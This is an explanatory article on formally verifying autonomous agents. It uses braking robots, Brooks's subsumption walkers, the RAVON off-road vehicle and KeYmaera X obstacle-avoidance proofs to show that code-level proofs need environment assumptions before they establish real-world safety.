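# Verifying safety when behaviour emerges from coupling between agent and environment

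## Why correct code does not settle what an agent will do

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to programs, microchips and trained neural networks, which are programs whose numerical settings come from data rather than from a programmer. Its main attraction over testing is that a proof covers every input its premises allow, not just the inputs someone tried.

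An agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, an autopilot, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. An agent's output changes its surroundings, which then supply its next input, whereas a sorting routine receives a list, returns a list and stops. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its program, so a proof about the program alone may not establish what the agent will do.

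### Two systems, each driving the other

A well-known mathematical description of this loop comes from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treated an agent and its environment as two dynamical systems that produce the agent's behaviour between them. A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. Let x stand for the state of the agent (the contents of its memory, say) and y for the state of the environment. Then, in a lightly relabelled version of the notation in Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*:

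dx/dt = f(x, sense(y))

dy/dt = g(y, act(x))

In the first equation, the agent's rate of change depends on its current state and on what its sensors pick up from the environment. In the second, the environment's rate of change depends on its current state and on the agent's actions. Together they describe a coupled system, also called a closed loop, in which each part's output is the other's input. The boundary between the parts is a matter of convention. For a robot, it is often convenient to treat only the program as the agent and to count the wheels, the floor and the robot's own position as environment.

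Source code corresponds to f. Someone who knows f completely still cannot compute what the agent will do next week, because the equation for x has an input that f does not supply. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) uses the standard terms for this: each part alone is nonautonomous, meaning that it is driven by outside inputs, and only the whole is autonomous, meaning that its present state fully determines its future. The same holds when time moves in steps, as it does for software. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the agent's state fixes an action, the environment changes in response and returns a sensor value, and the agent's state then updates, so computing even one step requires both the agent's rule and the environment's.

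On this account, behaviour is a trajectory of the pair (x, y), the path that the two states trace together over time. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes a simulated agent that slides left and right along the bottom of a flat world while objects fall towards it. A network of fourteen artificial neurons steers the agent. A genetic algorithm, which breeds better designs over many generations, had tuned the network to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Over 10,000 trials from random starting positions, the best agent averaged 97.08% on Beer's performance score. Yet it catches any diamond that starts exactly above it, because body, network and world are then symmetrical and nothing pushes the agent to one side. This failure follows from the network's settings and the diamond's starting position together.

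A change in the surroundings can also alter behaviour without doing any harm. Wheeler, in *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1994), described a simulated robot whose controller had evolved to bring it to the centre of a round arena with a wall 15 units high. An analysis that combined the controller with what the robot would see from each position predicted one stable pattern, a very tight circle around the centre. When the wall was lowered to 5 units and the controller left unchanged, the same analysis predicted two stable patterns, and trials confirmed this. Both patterns happened to count as success. Roboticists call this kind of behaviour emergent, and a familiar example is the walking of some reflex-driven robots.

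### The same program on two floors

A wheeled robot drives at 2 m/s towards a wall. Its program has one safety rule, which commands full braking from the moment the measured distance to an obstacle falls to 1 m until the robot stops. In this example, the distance sensor is perfect and the brakes respond to its readings without delay. A body that starts at speed v and slows at a constant rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops.

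On a dry floor that allows braking at 4 m/s², the robot needs 4/8 = 0.5 m to stop, so it stops half a metre short of the wall. On a wet floor that allows only 1 m/s², it needs 4/2 = 2 m. It has only 1 m, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

In both runs, the same program receives the same reading, issues the same command at the same moment, and does what its programmer specified. A reviewer who stepped through the code after the crash would find no bug. The robot crashes if it brakes at less than 2 m/s², the rate needed to stop from 2 m/s in 1 m. Its braking rate depends on the tyres and the floor, and need not appear anywhere in the code. In the two equations, only g differs between the two floors.

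### What a proof can be about

A *code-level guarantee* is a proof that a program produces the specified outputs for its inputs. For the robot, it would show that every reading of 1 m or less leads to a braking command, whatever the program was doing before. Such proofs are useful because programs do overflow, lock up and mishandle rare inputs. But the robot's proof would hold on both the wet floor and the dry one, so it could not be used to distinguish the safe run from the crash.

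Suppose instead that the robot carries a camera and that a trained network decides when to brake. A *network-level guarantee* is a proof about the network's input-output behaviour, one decision at a time, for example that it outputs "brake" for every image in some precisely described set. This is harder to obtain, because nobody can check a network by reading it as they would a short program. The proof still does not account for the floor, or for how each decision affects the images that the network receives later.

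A *closed-loop guarantee* is a proof about all the trajectories of the agent together with an environment model, which describes mathematically how the surroundings can behave and respond to actions. For the robot, the model would include the wall, the law of motion and a range of possible braking rates. If the lowest rate is 2 m/s², the robot provably never hits the wall. If the lowest rate is 1 m/s², no such proof exists, because the robot crashes in some trajectories. The engineer then knows to change the design, perhaps by having the robot brake 2 m from the wall instead of 1 m, or by limiting its speed to 1.4 m/s. Engineers have produced such guarantees for real machines, including their physical motion.

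Only the closed-loop guarantee concerns collisions. Unlike the others, it depends on a model of the environment, so it applies to the real robot only if that model allows for how the real floor behaves.

The phrase "model-level guarantee" blurs this distinction because "model" means the trained network in machine learning but the description of the surroundings in control engineering. "We verified the model" could therefore mean that somebody proved a fact about a network's outputs or about a robot moving through a mathematically described room. The terms "network" and "environment model" avoid the confusion.

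### Requirement, specification and world

Software engineers had a precise account of this gap decades ago. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separated three statements that people tend to run together. The requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold out in the world. The specification, S, describes what the machine does at its interface with the world, and it may mention only events that the machine can detect or cause. The environment properties, E, are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does; later writers often call them domain assumptions. The engineer's task is to find an S for which

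E, S ⊢ R

that is, for which the requirement follows logically from the environment properties and the specification together. Jackson and Zave also kept two grammatical moods apart. R and S are wishes. E is a description, and observation could show it to be false.

Jackson and Zave's worked example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries or make anybody insert a coin. To show that the computer can meet the requirement, Jackson and Zave need to know that pushes and entries alternate and that nobody can push a locked barrier. They also rely on the turnstile's hydraulic damping, which guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push.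 So once the last paid-for visitor has pushed, the computer has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier.

Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that uses this allowance to delay locking, since another coin may arrive in the meantime and make locking unnecessary. The choice is sensible, and it shows how good engineering can use up the margin in an assumption. If the damper leaks and the gap between pushes shrinks to 500 milliseconds, a computer that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but people can enter without paying.

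For the braking robot the pieces look like this:

- **R:** the robot never runs into an obstacle.
- **S:** the program never commands more than 2 m/s, and it commands full braking whenever the measured distance is 1 m or less.
- **E:** the measured distance is the true distance, obstacles stay where they are, the motors and brakes respond at once to commands, and the floor allows braking at 2 m/s² or more.

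A code-level guarantee proves S, but deriving R also requires E. Each clause in E is an *environment assumption*, a statement about the world that the proof relies on but does not establish. When one of these assumptions is false, the derivation is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to believe R. A false assumption can go unnoticed for a long time, partly because it does not always lead to an accident. A robot that happens to be moving at 1 m/s on the wet floor stops in half a metre and hits nothing.

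The division of labour also helps to hide the agent's dependence on its environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, described a specification as giving the implementer enough information to build the machine with no further knowledge of the environment. That is convenient for the programmer, but it puts the burden on whoever wrote the environment assumptions, E, and nothing guarantees that the list is complete. Seater and Jackson, in *Problem Frame Transformations*, noted that the established method for splitting a requirement into a specification and a set of assumptions gave designers a catalogue of common patterns but no other procedure, and they proposed a more systematic one.

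### Keeping the coupled system out of bad states

The robot's requirement is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up within finite time. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its destination. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies every safety property about collisions, so a proof of safety does not show that a robot is useful.

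Such a proof is about joint states. Virgo and colleagues define a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state, and point out that starting inside the good set does not guarantee staying there. For the robot, the distance d to the wall and the speed v are enough to describe the joint state. The *reachable set* is all the states that the coupled system can enter from its permitted starting states. Suppose the robot starts 5 m from the wall at 2 m/s. On the dry floor, the reachable set runs from there to 1 m from the wall at constant speed, then along a curve that ends at 0.5 m with the robot at rest. On the wet floor, it includes the state in which d is zero and v is 1.4 m/s. A safety property holds exactly when the reachable set contains no bad state.

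Computing a reachable set is easy here and can be very hard for a realistic machine. A common way round the difficulty is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. For the robot, a suitable candidate is

v² ≤ 2bd

which means that the stopping distance is no longer than the distance left. On the dry floor, b is 4. At 5 m the condition reads 4 ≤ 40. When the robot has come within 1 m it reads 4 ≤ 8, and the program brakes. During braking, both sides shrink at the same rate, 2bv, so the right side stays ahead until the robot stops. The condition therefore holds throughout, and a robot that satisfies it cannot be moving when d is zero. That completes a small closed-loop proof.

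On the wet floor, b is 1. The condition holds at 5 m (4 ≤ 10) and just holds at 2 m (4 ≤ 4). Below 2 m it fails, and no braking can prevent the crash. The program, correctly following its specification, does not brake until the sensor reads 1 m, which is a metre too late.

An invariant may include states that the system never enters, as long as none of them is bad. Virgo and colleagues remark that proving one such set adequate may be much easier than finding the largest. Showing that a system eventually settles down does not prove that it is safe. The braking equation for the wet floor brings the robot to rest 1 m beyond the face of the wall, so the robot would hit the wall before it stopped. McShaffrey and Beer study the same situation in models of living things, where an organism may be heading for a stable, healthy state but die on the way because its path crosses a limit that it cannot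 survive.

All of these calculations take b as given. Somebody has to measure the floor, restrict the robot to floors of a known kind, or equip it to detect a slippery surface in time. This is manageable for a robot in a warehouse, but it becomes harder as the surroundings become less definite. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agents built on large language models now plan actions across tools and environments for which nobody supplied a complete task-specific model in advance. For such an agent, much of E may never have been written down. For any proof about an agent, we should therefore ask who establishes the environment assumption and what happens when it is false.

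## Robots built from layered reflexes

In the mid-1980s, some roboticists began to build machines that relied on simple reflexes and constant contact with their surroundings. The best-known design is the *subsumption architecture* of Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks left out the internal description of the world that traditional robots updated from their sensors, along with the plan they computed from it and then carried out.

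A subsumption controller consists of layers that run in parallel, each connecting sensors to motors and producing its own behaviour. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes three layers on a robot named Allen. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and steered the robot along the sum of these forces. It also halted the robot when something stood directly ahead. The next layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the repulsive forces, so Allen wandered while avoiding obstacles. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them.

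Each layer is built from finite state machines, small programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states and exchange short messages along wires. Because layers can send conflicting commands to the same motor, a higher layer can *inhibit* a wire, which blocks the messages on it, or *suppress* it, which replaces them with the higher layer's own. On Brooks's walking robot, either effect lasted two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. When it stopped, the lower layer took over again.

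The controller has no central store of knowledge about the world. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough. He took this idea furthest in Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from office desks. Herbert's modules sent no messages to one another. One module drove the robot until its arm lined up with a can. The arm modules started moving the arm when wheel sensors showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could give Herbert a can and the arm would retract as usual. The link between finding a can and picking it up ran through the wheels, the floor and the desk, so nobody could have found it by reading the code.

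### How six legs produce a gait

Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, applied the method to a six-legged robot about 35 cm long and 1 kg in weight. One motor on each leg swings it forwards and backwards, and another lifts and lowers it. The simplest version that walks has 32 machines: five for each leg and two that serve all the legs. A step happens like this:

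1. A shared "walk" machine sends a trigger message to one leg, and a machine on that leg lifts it.
2. Another machine on the leg detects the raised position and swings the leg forward.
3. A shared "balance" machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs. Because one leg is now further forward, it sends out a message to move back slightly. The raised leg's own reflex suppresses this message, so only the other legs respond.
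4. The legs on the ground sweep backwards against the floor, which pushes the body forward.
5. A machine that lowers its leg whenever the leg is up puts the raised leg down again.

The walk machine sets the order in which the legs lift. If it triggers three legs together every 1.2 seconds, the robot walks with an alternating tripod gait, as many insects do. If it triggers a different leg every 0.4 seconds, a ripple runs from the back legs to the front. But neither the walk machine nor any other machine in the robot contains a description of a stride or a command to move the body forward.

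This version of the robot gets no feedback from the ground. Its reflexes respond to the leg positions the controller last commanded, so the same messages would circulate even if somebody held the robot in the air, but the body moves forward only if the feet grip the floor.

Brooks later added sensors, and one addition shows how a useful reflex can cause problems through its effect on the body. On rough ground, a leg that lands on an obstacle carries more load than usual, so he added machines that lift a leg slightly when the force on it is too high. In tests with a 5 cm high obstacle, this reduced the standard deviation of the pitch readings from 3.592 to 2.325. When the body tilted steeply, however, the legs at one end carried most of the weight, so the reflex lifted them. The body then sagged and tilted further. Brooks added two more machines that switch off the reflex at steep angles,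 and the standard deviation fell to 1.921. The complete network of 57 machines could follow a person who walked slowly.

Brooks thought debugging was easy because anyone could watch how the robot interacted with the world. He conceded in 1990 that designers were relying on "expectations without hard proofs", and he did not expect a theory of that interaction soon. Harper and Winfield's *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control* quotes his later admission, in the preamble to a reprint of his original paper, that there had "to date been no decent mathematical analysis" of its ideas. Brooks added that one might be possible but would need very deep insights.

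Watching a 1 kg robot run indoors is a reasonable way to test it, but observation is a weaker basis for trusting a heavy vehicle near people. Engineers still face this problem with newer designs that build complex behaviour from simple parts, such as behaviour trees. *BehaVerify* (2026) offers a tool for verifying behaviour trees.

### RAVON's velocity control

The University of Kaiserslautern built RAVON, an off-road vehicle that drives itself. *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON* (Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues, 2007) reports that it weighs 400 kg, has a top speed of 3 m/s and can climb 45-degree slopes. It carries a stereo camera and two laser scanners, and its bumpers connect directly to an emergency stop.

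Its controller is a network of behaviours, but the behaviours blend their commands where Brooks's layers replaced one another's. Each has an activity between 0 and 1:

a = p · s · (1 − i)

Here p is how strongly the behaviour responds to its current inputs, s is how far the rest of the network has activated it, and i is how far other behaviours inhibit it. A fusion behaviour then combines competing commands u₁, u₂ and so on into an average weighted by activity:

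u = (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

If the higher layers request 3 m/s and an obstacle comes moderately close, a slow-down behaviour with activity 0.25 outputs a velocity of zero and inhibits the higher layers' request, reducing its activity to 0.75. The fused command is (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0) / 1 = 2.25 m/s. If the obstacle comes closer and the slow-down behaviour's activity reaches 1, the command is zero. RAVON uses this mechanism in two separate behaviours, one for slowing down and one for stopping.

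Proetzsch and colleagues rewrote this part of the network in Quartz, a synchronous programming language. A synchronous program runs in steps of one time unit, and computations within a step count as instantaneous, so behaviours that run in parallel can combine in only one way. A compiler turned the program into a transition system, which lists its possible states and the moves between them. A model checker, which searches all reachable states for violations of a requirement, then tested eight specifications.

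The specifications are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what is true always, eventually or in some possible future. One of them reads:

`AG (si_scanner_distance <= STOP_OBSTACLE_DISTANCE -> co_velocity == 0)`

"AG" means "in every reachable state", so the formula requires the commanded velocity to be zero whenever the laser scanner reads the stop distance or less. Another formula rules out needless slowing. It requires the commanded velocity to equal the velocity sent by the higher layers whenever the camera and the scanner both read a large enough distance and roll and pitch are within tolerance. Such formulas would be trivially true if their conditions never arose, so Proetzsch and colleagues also checked that each condition can arise.

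The model checker could not handle numbers with decimal points, so the Quartz program used integers of limited size. The system had 1,024 reachable states with 3-bit integers, and each extra bit multiplied that number by about eight, to more than 33 million at 8 bits. Checking all eight specifications with 8-bit integers still took less than nine seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, because the checker represents large sets of states compactly instead of listing them one by one. Proetzsch and colleagues exported the verified program to C so that it could replace the original module in the vehicle.

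### From a zero command to a stationary vehicle

Proetzsch and colleagues concluded that "it can be guaranteed that the robot slows down and stops" as the specifications require. Taken literally, this goes beyond what they proved. Their formulas contain variables for sensor readings and for the requested and commanded velocities, but not for the vehicle's actual velocity, the slope, the grip of the tyres or the position of an obstacle. The proof is therefore a code-level guarantee. To conclude that RAVON stops in time, an engineer also needs environment assumptions about its brakes, the terrain and its sensors.

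Slope alone can greatly increase braking distance. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a vehicle that brakes from 3 m/s with all its wheels needs about 0.8 m to stop on level ground. On a descent of 20 degrees, much gentler than the slopes RAVON can climb, it needs about 2.1 m. The stop distance in the formula is a fixed parameter, and the proof does not relate it to either figure. The specification for gradual slowing also does not ensure that the vehicle is already moving slowly when it reaches the stop distance. It requires a commanded velocity below the maximum and above zero, so a reduction from 3 m/s to 2.9 m/s could satisfy it.

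If the sensors miss an obstacle and every reading is clear, the formula against needless slowing requires the program to pass on the requested velocity unchanged. The verified program would therefore still meet its specification if it drove RAVON into the obstacle at whatever speed the higher layers had requested, and only the bumpers would then trigger a stop.

The missing premises can be written into the argument, as *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) does for a robot that searches a grid for a person. Verifying the agent's program covers what the robot comes to believe. Proving that the robot actually finds the person also requires assuming that the sensors detect people accurately, the motors work and the person stays still. With a similar list for RAVON, its operators would have known what to measure before relying on the proof.

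The proof is still valuable because it covers every possible sequence of readings, including contradictory ones in which the camera reports open ground and the scanner reports an obstacle. It also holds whatever the higher layers request, so engineers can change the route planner without verifying the stopping behaviour again.

Model checking can cover the combined output of several interacting behaviours, which is hard to predict from the behaviours one at a time. Proetzsch and colleagues considered replacing the weighted average with a simpler rule that gives full control to the most active behaviour. The model checker showed that this would violate some of the specifications. Depending on the details, the vehicle either received no command to slow down before an abrupt stop, or could receive a higher velocity than the higher layers had requested.

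### Proving that a vehicle settles at its goal

Harper and Winfield tried to supply the mathematics that Brooks had found lacking, and they included the machine's motion in it. Their main tool is the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere around it. If V keeps falling along every path the system can take, the system must settle at the goal, as a ball with friction comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

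Momentum complicates this. Motors exert forces, and forces take time to change a velocity. A vehicle that is moving away from its goal will continue to do so for a while however hard its motors work against the motion, and V rises in the meantime. Harper and Winfield therefore proved theorems that allow V to rise, provided that the rise is slowing quickly enough. If V starts at V₀ and rises at a rate of at most r, and this rate falls by at least c every second, then V never exceeds

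V₀ + r²/(2c)

The added term has the same form as the braking robot's stopping distance, with r in place of speed and c in place of braking rate.

The theorems also give a precise meaning to subsumption. A behaviour needs to act only when V is not already falling towards its goal. If the lower layers are moving the vehicle the right way, the behaviour can produce no output and leave them in control. When it takes over, it may drive the vehicle into states where the designers have not shown a lower behaviour to be stable. Harper and Winfield add *protection modules* that intervene at the edge of the permitted region.

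To design a behaviour, an engineer needs a model of the machine's dynamics and a grid of points covering the states around the goal. For each point, the engineer selects the action that most slows the rise of V. Harper and Winfield tested the method on a simulated aircraft that was supposed to fly straight and level at 67 m/s, with one layer controlling its velocity and a higher one controlling its attitude, or orientation. From various starting conditions, the aircraft reached a small region around the target attitude and stayed there, but it did not settle exactly on the target because the modules disturbed one another.

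This argument applies to the coupled system because it includes the aircraft's equations of motion, but the property it addresses is liveness. Harper and Winfield state that their procedure does not produce provable safety, and they left to future work a theorem that would limit how close the system can come to a hazard. They also acknowledge that calculations at a finite set of grid points do not strictly prove stability between those points. The simulated actuators responded instantly, which real ones cannot do, so the result might not carry over to a real aircraft.

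### Putting uncertainty into the model

A behaviour-based robot is a *hybrid system*, meaning that it combines discrete decisions (which behaviour has control) with continuous physical change (the motion that follows). *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata* (Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues, 1999) showed that a model with one discrete state for each behaviour may switch between them infinitely often in a finite time. No real computer can do this, so a proof about such a model may not hold for the robot. The paper dealt with the problem by adding extra states to the model.

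In *Stochastic hybrid systems modeling and performance verification of behavior-based robots*, Zhang and Lin (2015) added uncertainty about the sensors, actuators and environment. They described each with a stochastic kernel, which gives the probabilities of what happens next for every current state and action. They then simplified the model and used model checking to test whether the robot avoids bad states and reaches desired ones.

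This kind of model can represent a missed obstacle or a skidding wheel as an event with some probability, whereas RAVON's formulas could represent neither. Its assumption about the environment is that these probabilities are right. If someone estimates a scanner's error rate in clear weather and the robot then drives through fog, the calculated risk does not apply to those conditions.

### Checking RAVON's larger network

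By 2016, the robot RAVON weighed about 750 kg and its controller was a network of more than 400 components. In *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control*, Kiekbusch (2016) tried to verify this network together with the robot's sensors and the surrounding obstacles.

Her method represents each ordinary behaviour as a set of five small automata, which the model checker Uppaal can explore. To keep the model manageable, she allowed signals that normally range from 0 to 1 to take only the values 0 and 1, and she left out the calculations inside each behaviour. Uppaal can check whether the right behaviour becomes active, and so whether the programmers connected the network properly, but it can't check how much the vehicle slows down because the model contains no velocities.

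In exchange, the model includes parts of the world that the 2007 formulas left out. One automaton places obstacles in the sectors around the vehicle. Others represent the sensors and the software that interprets their data, and still others can make these fail. Kiekbusch asked whether the behaviour that slows RAVON for obstacles ahead could stay inactive while an obstacle was in front. The checker found that it could, and its counterexamples showed that a failure anywhere between sensor and behaviour might be the cause. She then added to the question the condition that the sensors were working correctly, which made this environment assumption visible to other engineers. With that condition, the checker searched every state for the group of behaviours that uses the two-dimensional laser scanner and found no counterexample.

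That group of four behaviours had 13,371 states, and the check took seconds and about 40 MB of memory. When Kiekbusch ran the same check on a model of the surrounding group, which has about a dozen behaviours, the checker explored about 876 million states, taking 6.6 hours and more than 200 GB. This growth, known as state explosion, occurs because each new automaton can multiply the number of possible combinations of states. Leaving out automata that no other component depended on reduced the memory to roughly 60 GB, but the model still covered only a small fraction of the 400 components.

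Kiekbusch's main remedy was to shrink the network before checking it, for example by *slicing*, which keeps only the components that can influence the property in question. She pointed out that the behaviour she had checked does not itself determine whether RAVON slows down. A component further out in the network does, and the part of the network that feeds it was too large to check directly. *Performance Verification for Behavior-Based Robot Missions* (2015) also reports that an environment model and uncertainty can make the state space prohibitively large. Instead of listing the combinations, its method calculates probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

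For the proof to apply, "the sensors are working correctly" must mean that they detect every obstacle the vehicle could hit, which depends on the shapes of the obstacles as well as on the sensors. In one of Kiekbusch's simulated tests, RAVON had to stay at least 50 cm away from an overhanging obstacle in its path. With all its sensors on, it steered round the obstacle. With the three-dimensional scanner off, it drove straight ahead and hit it, and none of its evasion behaviours became active. Kiekbusch concluded that either the remaining planar scanner could not detect the obstacle or the software evaluating its data was faulty. A planar scanner measures distances in a single plane, so it can work perfectly and still miss an object that hangs above that plane.

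## A ground robot with a proof that covers its motion

RAVON's verified formulas went no further than the commanded velocity, so its engineers needed a separate argument that the vehicle itself would stop in time. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) gives such an argument for a broad class of wheeled robots. Its theorems are closed-loop guarantees because they cover the controller's decisions, the robot's motion and the obstacles around it.

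The controller follows the *dynamic window* algorithm, a well-known method of avoiding obstacles. At short intervals, the robot considers the curves it could drive next and rejects any on which it could not stop before reaching an obstacle. It then picks the remaining curve that best serves its goal. The theorems concern only the rejection step. They show that every remaining curve is safe, so a designer can change how the robot chooses among them without a new proof.

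### One formula for the robot and its surroundings

The robot is another hybrid system, and Mitsch and colleagues describe it with a *hybrid program*, which looks like an ordinary program but can also contain differential equations and open choices. For a robot driving in a straight line at speed s towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, the program is essentially this:

`( (a := −b ∪ (?s = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −s, s′ = a, t′ = 1 & s ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*`

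The part before `t := 0` is the controller, which sets the acceleration a. The symbol ∪ separates its options: brake at the full rate b, stay put if already stopped, or accelerate at the maximum rate A if a condition named "safe" holds. A question mark introduces a test, and any run of the program that fails a test is discarded.

The part in braces describes the motion. The distance shrinks at rate s, the speed changes at rate a, and a clock t keeps time. The motion can continue only while the conditions after the "&" hold. The first, s ≥ 0, prevents the brakes from driving the robot backwards. The second, t ≤ ε, lets the controller act again after at most ε seconds. The final asterisk repeats the whole cycle any number of times. The full model has the same structure but lets the robot drive forwards along arcs in two dimensions.

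*Differential dynamic logic* is a language for stating and proving facts about hybrid programs. If α is a hybrid program, [α]Q means that Q is true after every run of α. The safety theorems have the form

P → [α]Q

which means that if the starting condition P holds, every run of α ends in a state where Q holds. A run may end at any moment, even in the middle of a manoeuvre, so the formula covers every state that the robot passes through. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares it to a form of statement that computer scientists have long used to specify ordinary programs. For stationary obstacles, P requires the robot to start at rest and not touching anything, and Q requires its distance from every obstacle to be greater than zero.

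In Jackson and Zave's terms, Q is the requirement, and α contains both the specification of the controller and most of the environment properties. The theorem does not cover any specific software, so to apply it to a real controller, an engineer must also show that the code accelerates or picks a new curve only when the model allows it. Mitsch and colleagues note that another team had proved that a C program implements a specification of the dynamic window algorithm, and they present the two kinds of proof as complementary.

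### An obstacle that may do anything up to a top speed

When obstacles can move, the model needs a description of how they behave. A detailed prediction of pedestrians or other vehicles would often be wrong, so Mitsch and colleagues use one line:

`v := (∗, ∗); ?‖v‖ ≤ V`

The first half of the line assigns the obstacle any velocity, in any direction, and the second half keeps only the runs in which its speed is at most V. The theorem covers all of these runs, whether the obstacle wanders, stands still or heads straight for the robot. They include runs in which the obstacle reverses direction instantly, which no physical object can do, so the line is a conservative abstraction for anything that never exceeds V. In one version of the model, the obstacle can change its velocity any number of times between two of the robot's decisions, and the theorem still holds.

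Open choice also simplifies the model of the robot. A real controller has to search its sensor data for the nearest obstacle. The modelled controller instead picks an arbitrary obstacle position and tests whether the curve is safe with respect to it. A proof that holds for an arbitrary obstacle also holds for the nearest one, so the model can omit the search. The real robot must still detect every obstacle it could hit.

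The test ‖v‖ ≤ V is an environment assumption. If V is 1 m/s and a child runs across the robot's path at 3 m/s, the theorem does not cover that event. The condition t ≤ ε is another environment assumption, because it excludes the case where the robot's computer freezes. As with RAVON's formulas, the theorem would be trivially true if nothing could meet its conditions.

### The proof in three parts

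A run can repeat the control cycle any number of times, so nobody can check the runs one by one. The proof uses an invariant J and establishes three facts:

1. J holds at the start: P → J.
2. One cycle preserves J: J → [one cycle]J.
3. J is strong enough to imply safety: J → Q.

For stationary obstacles, J is

d > s²/(2b)

This is the braking robot's invariant, v² ≤ 2bd, with a strict inequality. The first fact is easy to prove because s is zero and d is positive at the start. The third is also easy, because s²/(2b) is never negative, so d must be greater than zero.

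The second fact needs a check of each option that the controller has. If the robot brakes, its distance from the obstacle and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the first stays larger. If it stays put, nothing changes. If it accelerates for t seconds, it covers st + At²/2 and reaches a speed of s + At. To preserve J, the distance that remains must exceed the new stopping distance:

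d − (st + At²/2) > (s + At)²/(2b)

Rearranging gives

d > s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + st)

The right side grows with t, so the worst case is the longest possible delay, t = ε. Substituting ε for t gives the condition "safe" in the hybrid program. The proof determines how much room the robot needs before it accelerates. The original dynamic window algorithm required only the first term, s²/(2b), and did not account for the delay before the robot can revise its decision.

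Curves make the second step harder. Circular motion is usually described with sines and cosines, but no algorithm can decide all arithmetic that includes them. Mitsch and colleagues instead represent the robot's direction by a pair of numbers. They also avoid calculating the exact path by proving that the robot stays inside a square centred on its last position, with a half-width equal to the distance driven since then.

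To match the square, the controller compares the safe distance with the larger of the robot's distances from the obstacle along the map's two axes. This is simple and cautious, but it can require more room than necessary, because an obstacle diagonal to the robot must be up to 1.41 times as far away as one along an axis.

People supply the invariants, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X fills in and checks the details. For stationary obstacles, people wrote 12 lines of guidance, from which the prover produced 30,355 steps in 89 seconds. The most complicated of the four main safety theorems needed about 174,000 steps and 17 minutes, mostly for arithmetic. According to Platzer, the part of KeYmaera X that must be correct for its proofs to be sound has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and other theorem provers have confirmed the underlying logic. But KeYmaera X uses outside programs such as Mathematica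 for arithmetic, and it can check their answers independently only for problems of moderate complexity.

### How much room the robot needs

A moving obstacle can approach while the robot is reacting and braking. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the full delay ε and then brakes to a stop, which takes ε + (s + Aε)/b seconds altogether. An obstacle moving at V covers V times that distance in metres, so the safe distance becomes

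d > s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + sε) + V(ε + (s + Aε)/b)

The example robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and takes up to 0.1 seconds to react. Moving obstacles have a top speed of 1 m/s. The table gives each part of the robot's safe distance in metres, first with these brakes and then with brakes half as strong.

| Part of the safe distance | Formula | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
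|---|---|---|---|
| Braking from the current speed | s²/(2b) | 1.0000 | 2.0000 |
| Driving on during the delay | sε + Aε²/2 | 0.2050 | 0.2050 |
| Losing the speed gained during the delay | (A/b)(sε + Aε²/2) | 0.1025 | 0.2050 |
| Total for stationary obstacles | | 1.3075 | 2.4100 |
| Approach of the obstacle | V(ε + (s + Aε)/b) | 1.1500 | 2.2000 |
| Total for moving obstacles | | 2.4575 | 4.6100 |

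Halving the braking rate nearly doubles both totals. Only the distance covered during the delay stays the same, because the brakes are not yet on.

Suppose an engineer programs the robot on the assumption that it can brake at 2 m/s², but the floor is wet and allows only 1 m/s². When the robot is just over 1.3075 m from a wall, its program allows it to accelerate. A tenth of a second later, it is moving at 2.1 m/s with about 1.10 m left. It now brakes as hard as it can, but needs about 2.2 m to stop and hits the wall at roughly 1.5 m/s. The theorem does not cover this run because it assumes that the brakes achieve the rate b.

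Mitsch and colleagues also proved a theorem for brakes that do not always deliver what the controller commands. It assumes that braking never falls below a known fraction of the commanded rate, and it covers the worst case, in which the robot accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground. If that fraction is one half, the safe distance for moving obstacles is again 4.61 m. A robot that kept this distance would be safe on the wet floor, but it would have to keep the larger distance on dry floors too unless it could tell wet floors from dry ones.

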